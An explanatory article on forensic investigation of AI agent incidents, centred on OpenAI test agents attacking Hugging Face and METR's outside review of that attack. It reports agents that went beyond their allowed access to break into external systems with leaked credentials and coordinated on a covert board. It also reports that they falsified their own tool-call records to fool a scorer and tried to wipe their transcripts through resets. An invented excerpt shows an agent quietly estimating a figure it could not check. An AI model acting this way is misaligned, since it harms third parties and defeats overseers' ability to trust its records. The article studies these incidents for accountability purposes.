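# Investigating AI agent incidents: how a forensic review is done and what it costs

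## What a forensic review of an AI agent is

A forensic review of an AI agent is an investigation, after an incident, into which AI system acted, what it did and why, and whether a person directed it. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools. It requests an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, receives the result and picks its next action, without a person approving each step. When an agent does something its developer did not intend, the developer, the victim and sometimes an outside party examine the records of the run. Their methods come from digital forensics, the older discipline of reconstructing events from computer data. The best-documented case so far is the July 2026 attack by several hundred OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

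### The record an agent leaves

The main evidence is the transcript, the record of one agent run from its instructions to its last action. In the invented excerpt below, an office agent has to add up a month of invoices, but one is missing.

| Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Add up the June invoices in the invoices folder and save the total. |
| Chain of thought | The list names twelve invoices but the folder holds eleven. The accounts archive may have the other one. |
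| Tool call | Open the folder "accounts archive" |
| Result | Access denied |
| Chain of thought | I can't open it. This supplier's May invoice was 1,900, so I'll use that figure. |
| Tool call | Save "June total: 48,210" |
| Result | Saved |

The chain of thought is the text a model writes while reasoning, before it acts or answers. A tool call is the model's request to run a command or use a service, and the software around the model logs the request and its result. A reviewer who had only the tool calls would know that the agent tried to open a closed folder and then saved a figure, but would need the chain of thought to learn that 1,900 of the total is a guess.

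Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, so the excerpt is a little over a hundred tokens long. Providers charge by the token. API credits are prepaid use of a model through its programming interface, which lets other software send text to the model. Investigators now use models to read transcripts, and a large review can use up many credits.

### The usual phases of digital forensics

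The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the standard procedure in its Special Publication 800-86, a 2006 guide to using forensic techniques in incident response. The procedure's four phases are collection, examination, analysis and reporting.

Collection means finding data that may be relevant to the incident and copying it without changing it. For the invoice agent, that would be the transcript, the archive's access log and the saved file, with a note of who copied what and when. During examination, the investigator narrows this material to the parts that matter, partly with software and partly by hand. If the agent had worked for a month, the investigator would have to find the seven entries above among many thousands. During analysis, the investigator draws conclusions about the questions that started the review, such as whether the agent got into the archive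 and whether anyone told it to estimate. It is legitimate to conclude that the data are insufficient to answer a question. The report then sets out the findings, how the investigator reached them and what remains uncertain.

The order is less strict in practice. An analyst who notices a gap in the data has to go back and collect more, even if the analysis is well advanced.

### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

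OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

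On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in a software-package store that other agents could also reach. Others replied, and the store became a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, many of them about ways to pass without solving the task. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 percent of them ran on an unreleased internal OpenAI research model, which METR calls HPIM, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Many agents stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

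Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached its data. OpenAI raised its own alarm on 19 July, over agents misusing its internal systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on 20 July and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly confirmed that both companies were looking at the same incident.

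An OpenAI team had already seen agents using a previous message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to another ExploitGym run in which agents were doing the same. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

### What changes when the actor is an AI agent

Investigators infer a human intruder's motive from conduct, unless the intruder confesses, but an AI agent's reasoning may be on record. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they had come to steal the test's solutions, according to the summary of its technical timeline reproduced in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI (2026) gave the same motive in its first public statement, on 21 July. METR read the agents' chains of thought and came to a somewhat different view. It found that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for clues about how the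 test's automated scorer worked, and that many already had a way to produce the answer. All three accounts describe cheating, but a developer who concluded from the first two that it only needed to lock up the solutions would have missed what most of the agents were after. A chain of thought is better evidence of motive than investigators of human intruders usually get. It can still leave out or misstate what drove an action, so it is weaker evidence than a confession under questioning.

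Investigators can sometimes run the agent again, giving it the same task as often as the budget allows and changing the conditions between runs. Because a model's output varies from run to run, measuring how often a behavior occurs over many runs is more informative than a single repetition. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product, which suggests that the conditions of the July run mattered a good deal. It is unclear how far this figure applies to the internal research model. METR could not query that model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it removed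 the most direct way of testing an explanation.

Like human intruders who delete logs, an AI agent can tamper with the record of what it did. Its transcript is usually the main evidence in a review, and the agent works inside some of the systems that produce it. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it reviewed, in which an agent had falsified a tool call, so that the transcript misstated the command or its output. Every case it found was a small and obvious experiment. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts, and do not seem to have been trying to fool investigators. But investigators have to rely on the same transcripts, and METR could not rule out subtler falsifications that it had missed.

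The amount of material also makes a review difficult. METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, for a total in the billions. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes fifty hours to read at 250 words a minute. Hugging Face had a far smaller log, of some 17,000 events, but also gave the reading to AI agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days. A review is also harder when many agents are involved. One agent found the credentials and posted them, others worked out how to use them, and others assigned the work, so no single transcript contains the whole attack. An investigator who reads all of one agent's run may learn very little about why it had a stolen password.

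### Three investigations of one incident

Hugging Face, the victim, investigated first. It had its own platform's logs and some of the agents' logs, which it recovered from an outside server that the agents had taken over and used as a base. From these it reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the summary in Schneier. Hugging Face was the only investigator with direct access to its own systems, so it was best placed to determine what the intruders had reached there. It reported that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a similar test. It could not see the message board, which was inside OpenAI's network, or the agents' reasoning. In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face could not say which model had attacked it, or whether the model was commercial or one that anybody can download.

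OpenAI investigated as the developer, and outside experts such as the security company CrowdStrike checked its key findings. OpenAI had the most evidence, including the transcripts, the contents of the package store, its own security alerts, and records of what the agents did to its systems between 13 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had shut them out. Unlike the other two investigators, it could also look back into training, where it found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the internal research model. It needed Hugging Face's help to investigate the other side of the break-in, and Hugging Face's reply about the credentials connected the two cases. The investigation's obvious weakness is that OpenAI was examining its own conduct and CrowdStrike was working on OpenAI's behalf. OpenAI's technical report includes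 unflattering material, such as the decision of 27 June, but readers cannot know what else the company's files contain.

METR carried out the third investigation with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits. They had access to the raw chains of thought in the 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Hugging Face had none of this. Since OpenAI already had it all, METR's contribution was a reading by people OpenAI did not employ. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied more on several occasions. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training,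 the extent of the security damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

The three accounts are not independent. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page timeline. METR took some technical details of the break-in from the two companies' timelines, and OpenAI drew on METR's work for its own report and had the right to remove non-public information from METR's. Agreement among all three is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources. It is strongest where they worked from separate records. According to the daily count in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the actions that Hugging Face recovered took place on 11 July, about twice as many as on any other day. METR counted messages on a board that Hugging Face had no access to and found that traffic peaked on the same date.

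## Agreeing the scope, the access and the right to publish

An outside reviewer needs the developer's consent, because the developer holds the transcripts and can usually refuse to show them. The two must first agree on what the reviewer will investigate, what it will see and what it may publish. METR and OpenAI reached their agreement on 29 July 2026, and the investigators started work at OpenAI's offices at 6:30 that evening.

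### What METR wanted from a full inquiry

One day earlier, METR had published a general proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log these incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead the investigation of the worst ones, or at least review it in depth.

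The proposal has two groups of questions. The first is about behaviour: which models took part and under what conditions, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded with each other, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second is about root causes. Investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. They would also ask whether the misbehaviour appeared suddenly and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove its cause.

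Transcripts alone are not enough to answer the second group of questions. METR asks to interview staff and to run every model involved, so that investigators can try to reproduce the behaviour. It also wants to run classifiers over the training data, using a model to flag, for example, every earlier episode of the same kind. For the most thorough inquiries, it suggests ablation tests, which show how behaviour changes when part of the training data is left out. METR expects an inquiry on this scale to take weeks or months. It also allows for narrower first investigations, such as the review at OpenAI, which would establish the basic facts sooner.

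| | METR's proposal of 28 July | Agreement of 29 July |
|---|---|---|
| Models involved and their instructions | Included | Included |
| How the agents' reasoning developed | Included | Included |
| Deception, and collusion between agents | Included | Included |
| Effectiveness of safeguards | Included | Out of scope |
| Whether the agents would have done worse | Included | Out of scope |
| Whether the incident fits a wider pattern | Included | Out of scope |
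| Origin in training, and whether fixes would work | Included | Out of scope |
| Running the models involved | Requested | Not possible for the main model |
| Classifiers over training data | Requested | Not part of the review |
| Interviews | Requested | Nine researchers |
| Time | Weeks or months | Two days planned, six used |

### Seven questions and eighteen days

The agreement listed seven questions:

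1. Which models took part in the attack, did OpenAI use them internally or only in tests, and were any of them never meant for release?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order did they happen?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate to a significant degree, and how?
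7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The seventh invites an answer that puts some of the blame on the test, which could benefit a developer, but the question was reasonable for a test with so many impossible tasks.

The second question produced details of the prompt that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents. OpenAI's own report left out the specific prompt, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR was able to report that the instructions told each agent to use one specified weakness in the target software and warned that any other approach would fail. This helps to explain why agents that could already produce the right answer kept looking for ways to fool the scorer.

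OpenAI also set the dates the review covered, 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the package store that day. METR could not check this because earlier events were out of scope. OpenAI chose 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, which both Hugging Face's account and the transcripts support. In practice, nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed were from 7 July or later, and Forlini gives the period of the review as 7 to 13 July.

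The end date excluded what may have been the more serious part of the incident. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between 13 and 19 July. OpenAI has published little about what the agents did with that access, and METR was not asked to investigate it.

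This cut-off also weakened a finding inside the scope. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, by which time agents probably had enough access to alter or delete messages. METR thought it unlikely that they had done so, because it had seen them try and fail earlier and saw little reason for them to do it. But it had no transcripts from that last week to check. A reviewer who agrees to an end date should therefore ask for records up to when the evidence was secured, even if the review itself covers a shorter period.

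### What the exclusions left open

METR came across several leads that it could not follow. One concerned OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are filters that block requests for help with hacking. They normally run on OpenAI's public models, but OpenAI had switched them off for the test. METR thought they would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this because the effectiveness of safeguards was out of scope. Without that test, it is harder to judge how much the July attack implies about the products that OpenAI sells.

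Another lead concerned training. Agents on the message board took on work that other agents assigned to them, although no person had told them to. One OpenAI researcher mentioned to METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain this, but METR could only record the remark. If this explanation is right, the agents were applying a trained habit in the wrong place, and a developer might look for a fix in how it trains collaboration.

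METR's count of about 700 attackers covers only Hugging Face. The Decoder, citing an OpenAI update, reports that credentials on four other platforms were also compromised, but METR's agreement did not allow it to assess whether the agents had used the same board to attack anyone else. METR also could not investigate whether the internal research model had influenced OpenAI's products indirectly, for example by generating training data for other models.

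METR's report describes from the outside what the agents did in one week and the reasons they gave. Readers have to rely on OpenAI's account alone for how the agents came to behave that way and whether its changes will stop it from happening again.

### Access on OpenAI's terms

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. The plan was for a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back for two days on 5 August and another two on 15 August. By the end of the first visit they had a partial draft, which OpenAI sent to their outside accounts the next morning.

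The reviewers had to request all their data, and OpenAI's staff decided how to select it and what was feasible to provide. This is a serious constraint, because reviewers can only ask for records they know or suspect exist. An investigator with direct access can search a system and find a log that nobody thought to mention.

METR did have one means of pressure, which was the right to report gaps in the data it received. On 3 August it sent OpenAI a detailed list of the broader data it would need to be confident that it had seen all the relevant activity, and offered to continue without that data as long as its report described the gaps. OpenAI took that option at first, saying that it would need substantially more time to assemble everything. After METR's next draft described the gap, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set of data. OpenAI may have been working towards this anyway, but METR's right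 to publish the limitation probably helped, and a developer gives up little by granting this right at the outset.

METR also asked nine OpenAI researchers what they made of the agents' behaviour and how the company had put the datasets together. It had requested people who were investigating the incident, so it heard from those who knew the material best. But their impressions came from OpenAI's own inquiry, which was still going on, so they are weaker evidence than the transcripts on any point where an outsider might disagree with the company.

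### Who controls the published text

OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the review in general. OpenAI had the right to redact anything else that was non-public, which included almost everything METR learned on the premises.

METR submitted its first report to OpenAI on 1 August, and OpenAI returned comments or redactions on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August. Some of the comments were not redactions, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Both organisations published on 26 August. OpenAI could take account of METR's conclusions when writing its own report, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before that day.

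The most visible restriction was on quoting the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw excerpts from chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR chose the thirty it considered most important and paraphrased others. It put the paraphrases in curly brackets and added angle brackets where it was unsure what the agent had meant. Readers cannot check a paraphrase against the original, and the exact words matter in a dispute about motive. Because of the limit, at least one passage was neither quoted nor paraphrased. In it, an agent that had found a better way of faking tool calls considered whether this would let it pass the test. METR described the passage in a sentence because the wording was too unclear to paraphrase fairly.

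Other redactions removed part of the reasoning behind a result. METR estimated how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because of container resets, which return an agent's working environment to an earlier state and can erase part of the record. It calculated 7.5 percent but believes the true figure is 3 to 4 percent. Its reasons for thinking the first number too high are redacted, so readers cannot check the correction. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the internal research model.

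In a one-sentence redaction summary at the top of the report, METR states that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is useful because METR saw the full version and could not truthfully have written that sentence if OpenAI had insisted on cutting something important without acknowledgement. The statement does not cover records that OpenAI never supplied, topics that were out of scope, or changes of tone and emphasis, which are not redactions. It also depends on METR's view of what is important to the seven questions. The removed material may well matter to a reader with a different question, such as how the research model was trained.

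METR has worked under both weaker and stronger terms. In October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers part of the company's own assessment of the dangers its models pose. The review discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto publication as well as to redact. Anthropic redacted nothing, but a veto makes it hard to learn much from a series of published reviews, because the public sees only those the company allowed.

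The terms were better for a second review, which covered the same document's section on AI systems that automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, states that Anthropic could redact non-public information. METR had an explicit right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was removed. Despite the right to redact, the published review included some disagreement with Anthropic. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

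### Was the review independent?

Critics of the OpenAI review objected that three people and six days were far too few for an incident of this size, and that the scope left out the rest of the agents' activity and its causes. Some refused to call the result independent because OpenAI could edit the report and METR depends on the company's goodwill for access to future incidents and free API credits. A few thought METR should have withdrawn publicly instead of lending its name to an inquiry on these terms. Others replied that even a limited outside report was much better than having only OpenAI's own.

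One demand was for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air accident. The board is a federal agency that can enter premises, inspect records and compel testimony, whereas OpenAI's reviewers could not compel access. Manufacturers and airlines take part in the board's investigations because it needs their technical knowledge, but they do not write its conclusions and cannot veto its report. Investigators of AI incidents could similarly have this kind of access and still work with the company's help.

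A footnote in METR's report addressed some of these criticisms before they were made. METR depends on good working relationships with developers and does not want to discourage them from voluntarily sharing information about incidents. The investigators knew that their work might lead other companies to keep outsiders away after a serious incident. They acknowledge that this affected judgement calls when they were drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

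The admission is candid. It means the report may be milder even in places where OpenAI asked for no changes, which the redaction summary would not show. Outsiders cannot judge how much milder. Still, METR contradicted OpenAI's public account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and it reported that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A reviewer mainly concerned with pleasing OpenAI would have had reason to play down both findings. The criticism is much stronger when applied to the scope, because METR's report cannot make up for questions that METR was not allowed to ask.

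METR's worry about deterrence is reasonable as long as disclosure is voluntary. It would be much weaker if the law required developers to admit investigators after a serious incident, because a company could not then avoid a harsh report by inviting no one. The disagreement is therefore partly about what to do before such a law exists. Critics could accept that METR got what it could in July and still think the arrangement is a poor model for the next incident.

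### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

The next voluntary inquiry had wider terms. On 30 July Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, announced that the company was planning an independent review with METR. METR's report on OpenAI had come out five days earlier and evidently did not deter Anthropic, though the company was also under pressure to show openness after disclosing the break-ins.

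Anthropic confirmed on 9 September that it had signed an agreement with METR. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can agree to extend it. Eight weeks is within the range that METR's July proposal gave for a full inquiry. METR is to receive transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which would let it look for a wider pattern, as it could not do at OpenAI. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR, which matters because employees who are unsure what is permitted tend to say less.

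By then there were four incidents to investigate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the fourth was found. The company's first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts and, for speed, relied on AI agents to find the relevant ones. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set from runs with internet access that the search had missed. It included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar or greater severity. Preparing the files for an outside reviewer had therefore uncovered an incident before METR reported anything.

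SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the agreement covers all four incidents. Anthropic has said that it will separately assess a fifth, which the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed after its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

METR does not appear to have published findings on the incidents by 4 November, eight weeks after the announcement. Its two reviews of the Risk Report are separate work, and Jurkovic and colleagues based theirs solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They expected later engagements to have different terms. Without a report on the incidents, it is too early to say whether the broader access led to better answers about causes.

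### What the law requires

Platformer noted that OpenAI did not have to publish as much as it did. Several laws require developers to report serious incidents, but to a regulator rather than the public, and mostly as the developer's own summary.

The European Union's AI Act has the most extensive rules. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that exposed a few datasets may not qualify. It is also uncertain how far the duty extends to a model that was never put on the market,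 such as OpenAI's internal research model.

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets out the details. Signatories agree to send a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and within two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. The report should cover the chain of events and, as far as the developer knows them, the root causes, including the model outputs that led to the incident. Signatories also agree to keep the documentation they gather about an incident for at least five years, but they don't have to store every agent's transcript in case an incident comes to light later.

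The Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. After a serious incident, providers must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The second duty would be useful in any investigation of an agent. But neither duty applies yet, and an agent taking a hacking test inside a developer's own network would not normally count as a high-risk system.

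California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The only other kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Behaviour that a test was designed to elicit does not count. Lawyers could argue about whether July's attack fits, because the agents faked tool calls, but mainly to fool a scorer, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking, not deception. The report can be a short, plain description, and it is exempt from California's public-records law.

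New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Neither state's law sets a period for keeping agents' transcripts. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers only the unredacted versions of safety documents that a developer has published with redactions.

None of these laws gives an independent researcher a right to read transcripts. The EU comes closest, because the Commission can demand documents from a provider, evaluate a general-purpose model itself and appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. These experts could get access that no developer had offered, but they would work for the regulator and on its questions. A criminal investigation can also compel disclosure. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. But criminal investigators want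 to know whether someone committed an offence, and they may never publish what they learn about the model.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* identifies the same weakness in incident reporting generally. Existing processes rely largely on public information, which leaves out sensitive records such as an agent's chain of thought or browser history. The paper proposes giving analysts activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the tools the agent used. METR negotiated access to a good part of this at OpenAI, but a reviewer would have no legal means of making a less willing company provide it.

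## Collecting the records and checking that they are complete and unaltered

At the start of the first visit, OpenAI gave METR's investigators about 80 transcripts and about 150,000 entries reconstructed from the agents' message board. The investigators asked for broader data during the visit and received about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, a full copy of the board. By their third visit, in mid-August, they had about sixteen times as many transcripts as at the start.

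| Visit | Transcripts | Board entries |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July, at the start | About 80, selected by OpenAI | About 150,000, reconstructed |
| 29–31 July, by the end | About 285, selected by OpenAI | About 1.2 million, full copy |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | The same 1.2 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300, mostly from one text search | The same 1.2 million |

The 1.2 million entries amount to about 70,000 messages and files. Agents posted to the board by creating folders in the shared package store and putting the message in the folder's name. Names have a length limit, so to share a file, an agent had to cut it into hundreds or thousands of pieces, each with its own folder. METR estimates that about 1.05 million of the entries are pieces of some 6,000 files and about 63,000 are separate messages. Most of the rest are probably also pieces of files. Counting each entry as a message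 would overstate the traffic about seventeenfold (own arithmetic).

Agents began their messages with "zz", which put the messages at the top of the list that other agents saw. OpenAI gave METR only the entries that began this way. This filter could have excluded messages from agents that ignored the convention, so METR and an OpenAI researcher examined the other 18.8 million entries in the same part of the store. Most of them seemed to come from attempts to cheat on hacking tasks, but they did not look like deliberate communication.

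### Two ways of choosing transcripts

The test involved tens of thousands of agents, so someone had to choose which transcripts to hand over. For the first two visits, OpenAI chose them by searching for signs of the intrusion. According to METR, the search terms included Hugging Face's web address, its internal systems, the vulnerabilities the agents used and the outside services they passed through. This is a quick way to find out how a break-in worked, and responders in a hurry usually start there.

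Searching the records for known signs of an attack produces a biased sample. Agents that joined the attack leave many traces, while an agent that read one message about it and went back to its task leaves few or none. An investigator who wanted to know what share of the agents that heard about the attack decided not to join would find mostly participants, and would wrongly conclude that hardly any agent had declined. The search would also miss any method that the responders had not yet noticed, because they would not have known to look for it.

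For the third visit, OpenAI used a rule close to one METR had proposed. OpenAI searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the name of the board's folder followed by "zz" and handed over every match: 1,074 transcripts from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule selects agents that had contact with the board, whatever they did afterwards, so it includes those that only read messages. It is simple enough that readers can work out what it misses, such as an agent that never touched this board.

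About a hundred of the 1,300 transcripts came only from the earlier selection (calculated here from rounded figures). Keeping both sets was useful because these transcripts suggest that some agents that showed signs of the intrusion had no recorded contact with the main board that week.

The fuller data let METR correct some mistakes. It had seen the word PHASEONE all over the board and assumed it meant a phase of some joint project. On the third visit, when METR could trace almost any message to its author, it learned that PHASEONE was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to one agent that had sent hundreds of work assignments to others. METR also discovered the falsified tool results only on this visit, with the help of both the new data and a new search.

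### Testing for completeness

Since every message on the board had an author, METR could use the board to measure what the transcripts lacked. If the transcripts were complete, the author of any message would be among them. The test has four steps:

1. List the messages that agents posted between 7 and 13 July, leaving out the pieces of files.
2. Draw 100 of them at random.
3. Search every transcript for the tool call that posted each message.
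4. Take the share of messages with a known author as an estimate of how much board activity the transcripts cover.

About 87 percent of the entries are pieces of files (own arithmetic), so without the first step a few large files would dominate the random draw and make it nearly useless. The draw matters because it does not depend on anyone's idea of which agents were important.

METR first ran the test in early August on the 285 selected transcripts. Of the 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR traced only three of those to an author. OpenAI later searched more closely and traced six. It then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, which it narrowed to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25 percent of those to an author in the set. The true share was probably slightly higher, because the search overlooked some authors. METR elsewhere gives it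 as roughly 30 percent.

On the third visit, METR repeated the test on the fuller set, this time with messages on any subject. An analysis agent, an AI agent that searches the evidence for the investigators, had instructions to try other methods whenever its first search failed. It found the exact tool call for 93 of the 100 messages. For another six it identified the agent but not the tool call, and for the remaining one it found neither.

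| Transcripts searched | Messages tested | Author found | 95% confidence interval (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285, first count | 15 about the attack | 3 (20%) | 4% to 48% |
| 285, OpenAI's closer search | The same 15 | 6 (40%) | 16% to 68% |
| 285, OpenAI's larger test | About 300 about the attack | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| 1,300, exact action found | 100 on any subject | 93 (93%) | 86% to 97% |
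| 1,300, agent found | The same 100 | 99 (99%) | 94.6% to 99.97% |

A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in at least 95 percent of repeated samples. The intervals here use the exact binomial method, which suits small samples and proportions close to 100 percent.

Fifteen messages is a very small sample, and a result of three out of fifteen is compatible with a set that contains anywhere from a twentieth to almost half of the attack activity. METR told OpenAI on 7 August that the set seemed to hold only a minority, which was a fair reading of three in fifteen but would have been hard to defend with six in fifteen. OpenAI's larger test confirmed that it had supplied only about a quarter of the relevant activity. OpenAI deserves credit for running the test and then providing the rest, since it had nothing obvious to gain from doing so. A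 reviewer mainly interested in one kind of message should draw a much larger sample from the start.

METR concluded from the final test that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant board activity. The best estimate, 99 percent, supports this, but the interval's lower limit is 94.6 percent, so the sample alone doesn't exclude a figure just under 95. "Very probably over 95 percent" would be safer. METR had another reason for confidence, since the text search should have returned nearly every ExploitGym agent that touched the board. It could also have drawn more messages with little extra work. Three failures in 300 would have given the same 99 percent estimate with a lower limit of about 97 (own arithmetic).

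The result also depends on six messages that METR matched to an agent from context, such as a name in the text. Agents on the board usually kept to one name, but there were cases of mistaken identity. If two of the six matches were wrong, the result would be 97 out of 100 and the lower limit about 91.5 percent (own arithmetic). The 93 exact matches are more reliable and support METR's other conclusion, that its transcripts contain a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

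None of this measures activity away from the board. If an agent attacked Hugging Face without posting anything, its actions could not appear in the sample, and the text search might have missed it too. To check for this, an investigator could pick some of the 17,600 recovered actions in Hugging Face's log at random and look for the agent behind each one.

### What stayed missing

The six messages without a matching action show how transcripts lose material. A container reset had erased the parts of the transcript in which one agent wrote two of them. That agent later remarked in its chain of thought that it didn't remember sending messages it could see on the board. Three other messages were sent half an hour, two hours and about three and a half hours after their senders' transcripts end. METR infers that some transcripts stop too early, but it does not know how many. Its detailed breakdown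 of the six messages adds up to seven, perhaps because it counts one message from an automatic program twice.

METR corrected its figure for the activity lost to resets from 7.5 percent to 3 or 4 percent without explaining why, and the traced messages allow a rough check of that change. If resets had erased 7.5 percent of the tool calls behind the messages, the sample should contain seven or eight such cases. It contains two, and the chance of finding two or fewer would be less than 2 percent (own arithmetic). This favours the lower figure, but only weakly, because both cases involve the same agent and a reset may also explain one of the other gaps.

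The gaps may matter even though they cover only a few percent, because they may not be random. METR saw weak circumstantial evidence that agents set off some resets while experimenting with their own tool calls. If so, the missing stretches are more likely than others to contain tampering. Some agents also tried to trigger resets to wipe their recent history. METR is fairly confident that none succeeded by 13 July, mainly because the board contains a long history of failed attempts. But an agent that had succeeded would have erased the attempt from its own transcript.

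An agent submits its answer at the end of its run, so with the ends of the records missing, METR saw less than it expected of how agents finally tried to pass the test. It knows a great deal about the cheating methods the agents developed, but much less about which ones they used.

Agents also communicated outside the main message board. They set up another board about five hours before the main one and left notes in other parts of the package store, including in the descriptive fields of stored items. OpenAI estimates that the main board contains at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned communication that went through the store. METR's observations were consistent with this estimate, but METR did not investigate carefully. Agents also shared files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. METR's searches of the transcripts suggest that these channels carried a small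 minority of the communication.

The largest gap in METR's records is before 6 July, when the package store was wiped. METR received only one transcript from before that date and no board activity from the ten days leading up to it. OpenAI attested that this period contained no critical steps towards the incident. But OpenAI's report describes agents installing programs in the store between 26 June and 4 July and passing credentials to each other, so an outside reader would have good reason to want the missing records.

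Ninety percent of a week's activity is plenty for describing what agents commonly did and why, but it is weaker evidence that something never happened. For example, METR found no agent that tried to warn a person about the attack, but the missing 10 percent could easily include one such attempt.

### Falsified tool results

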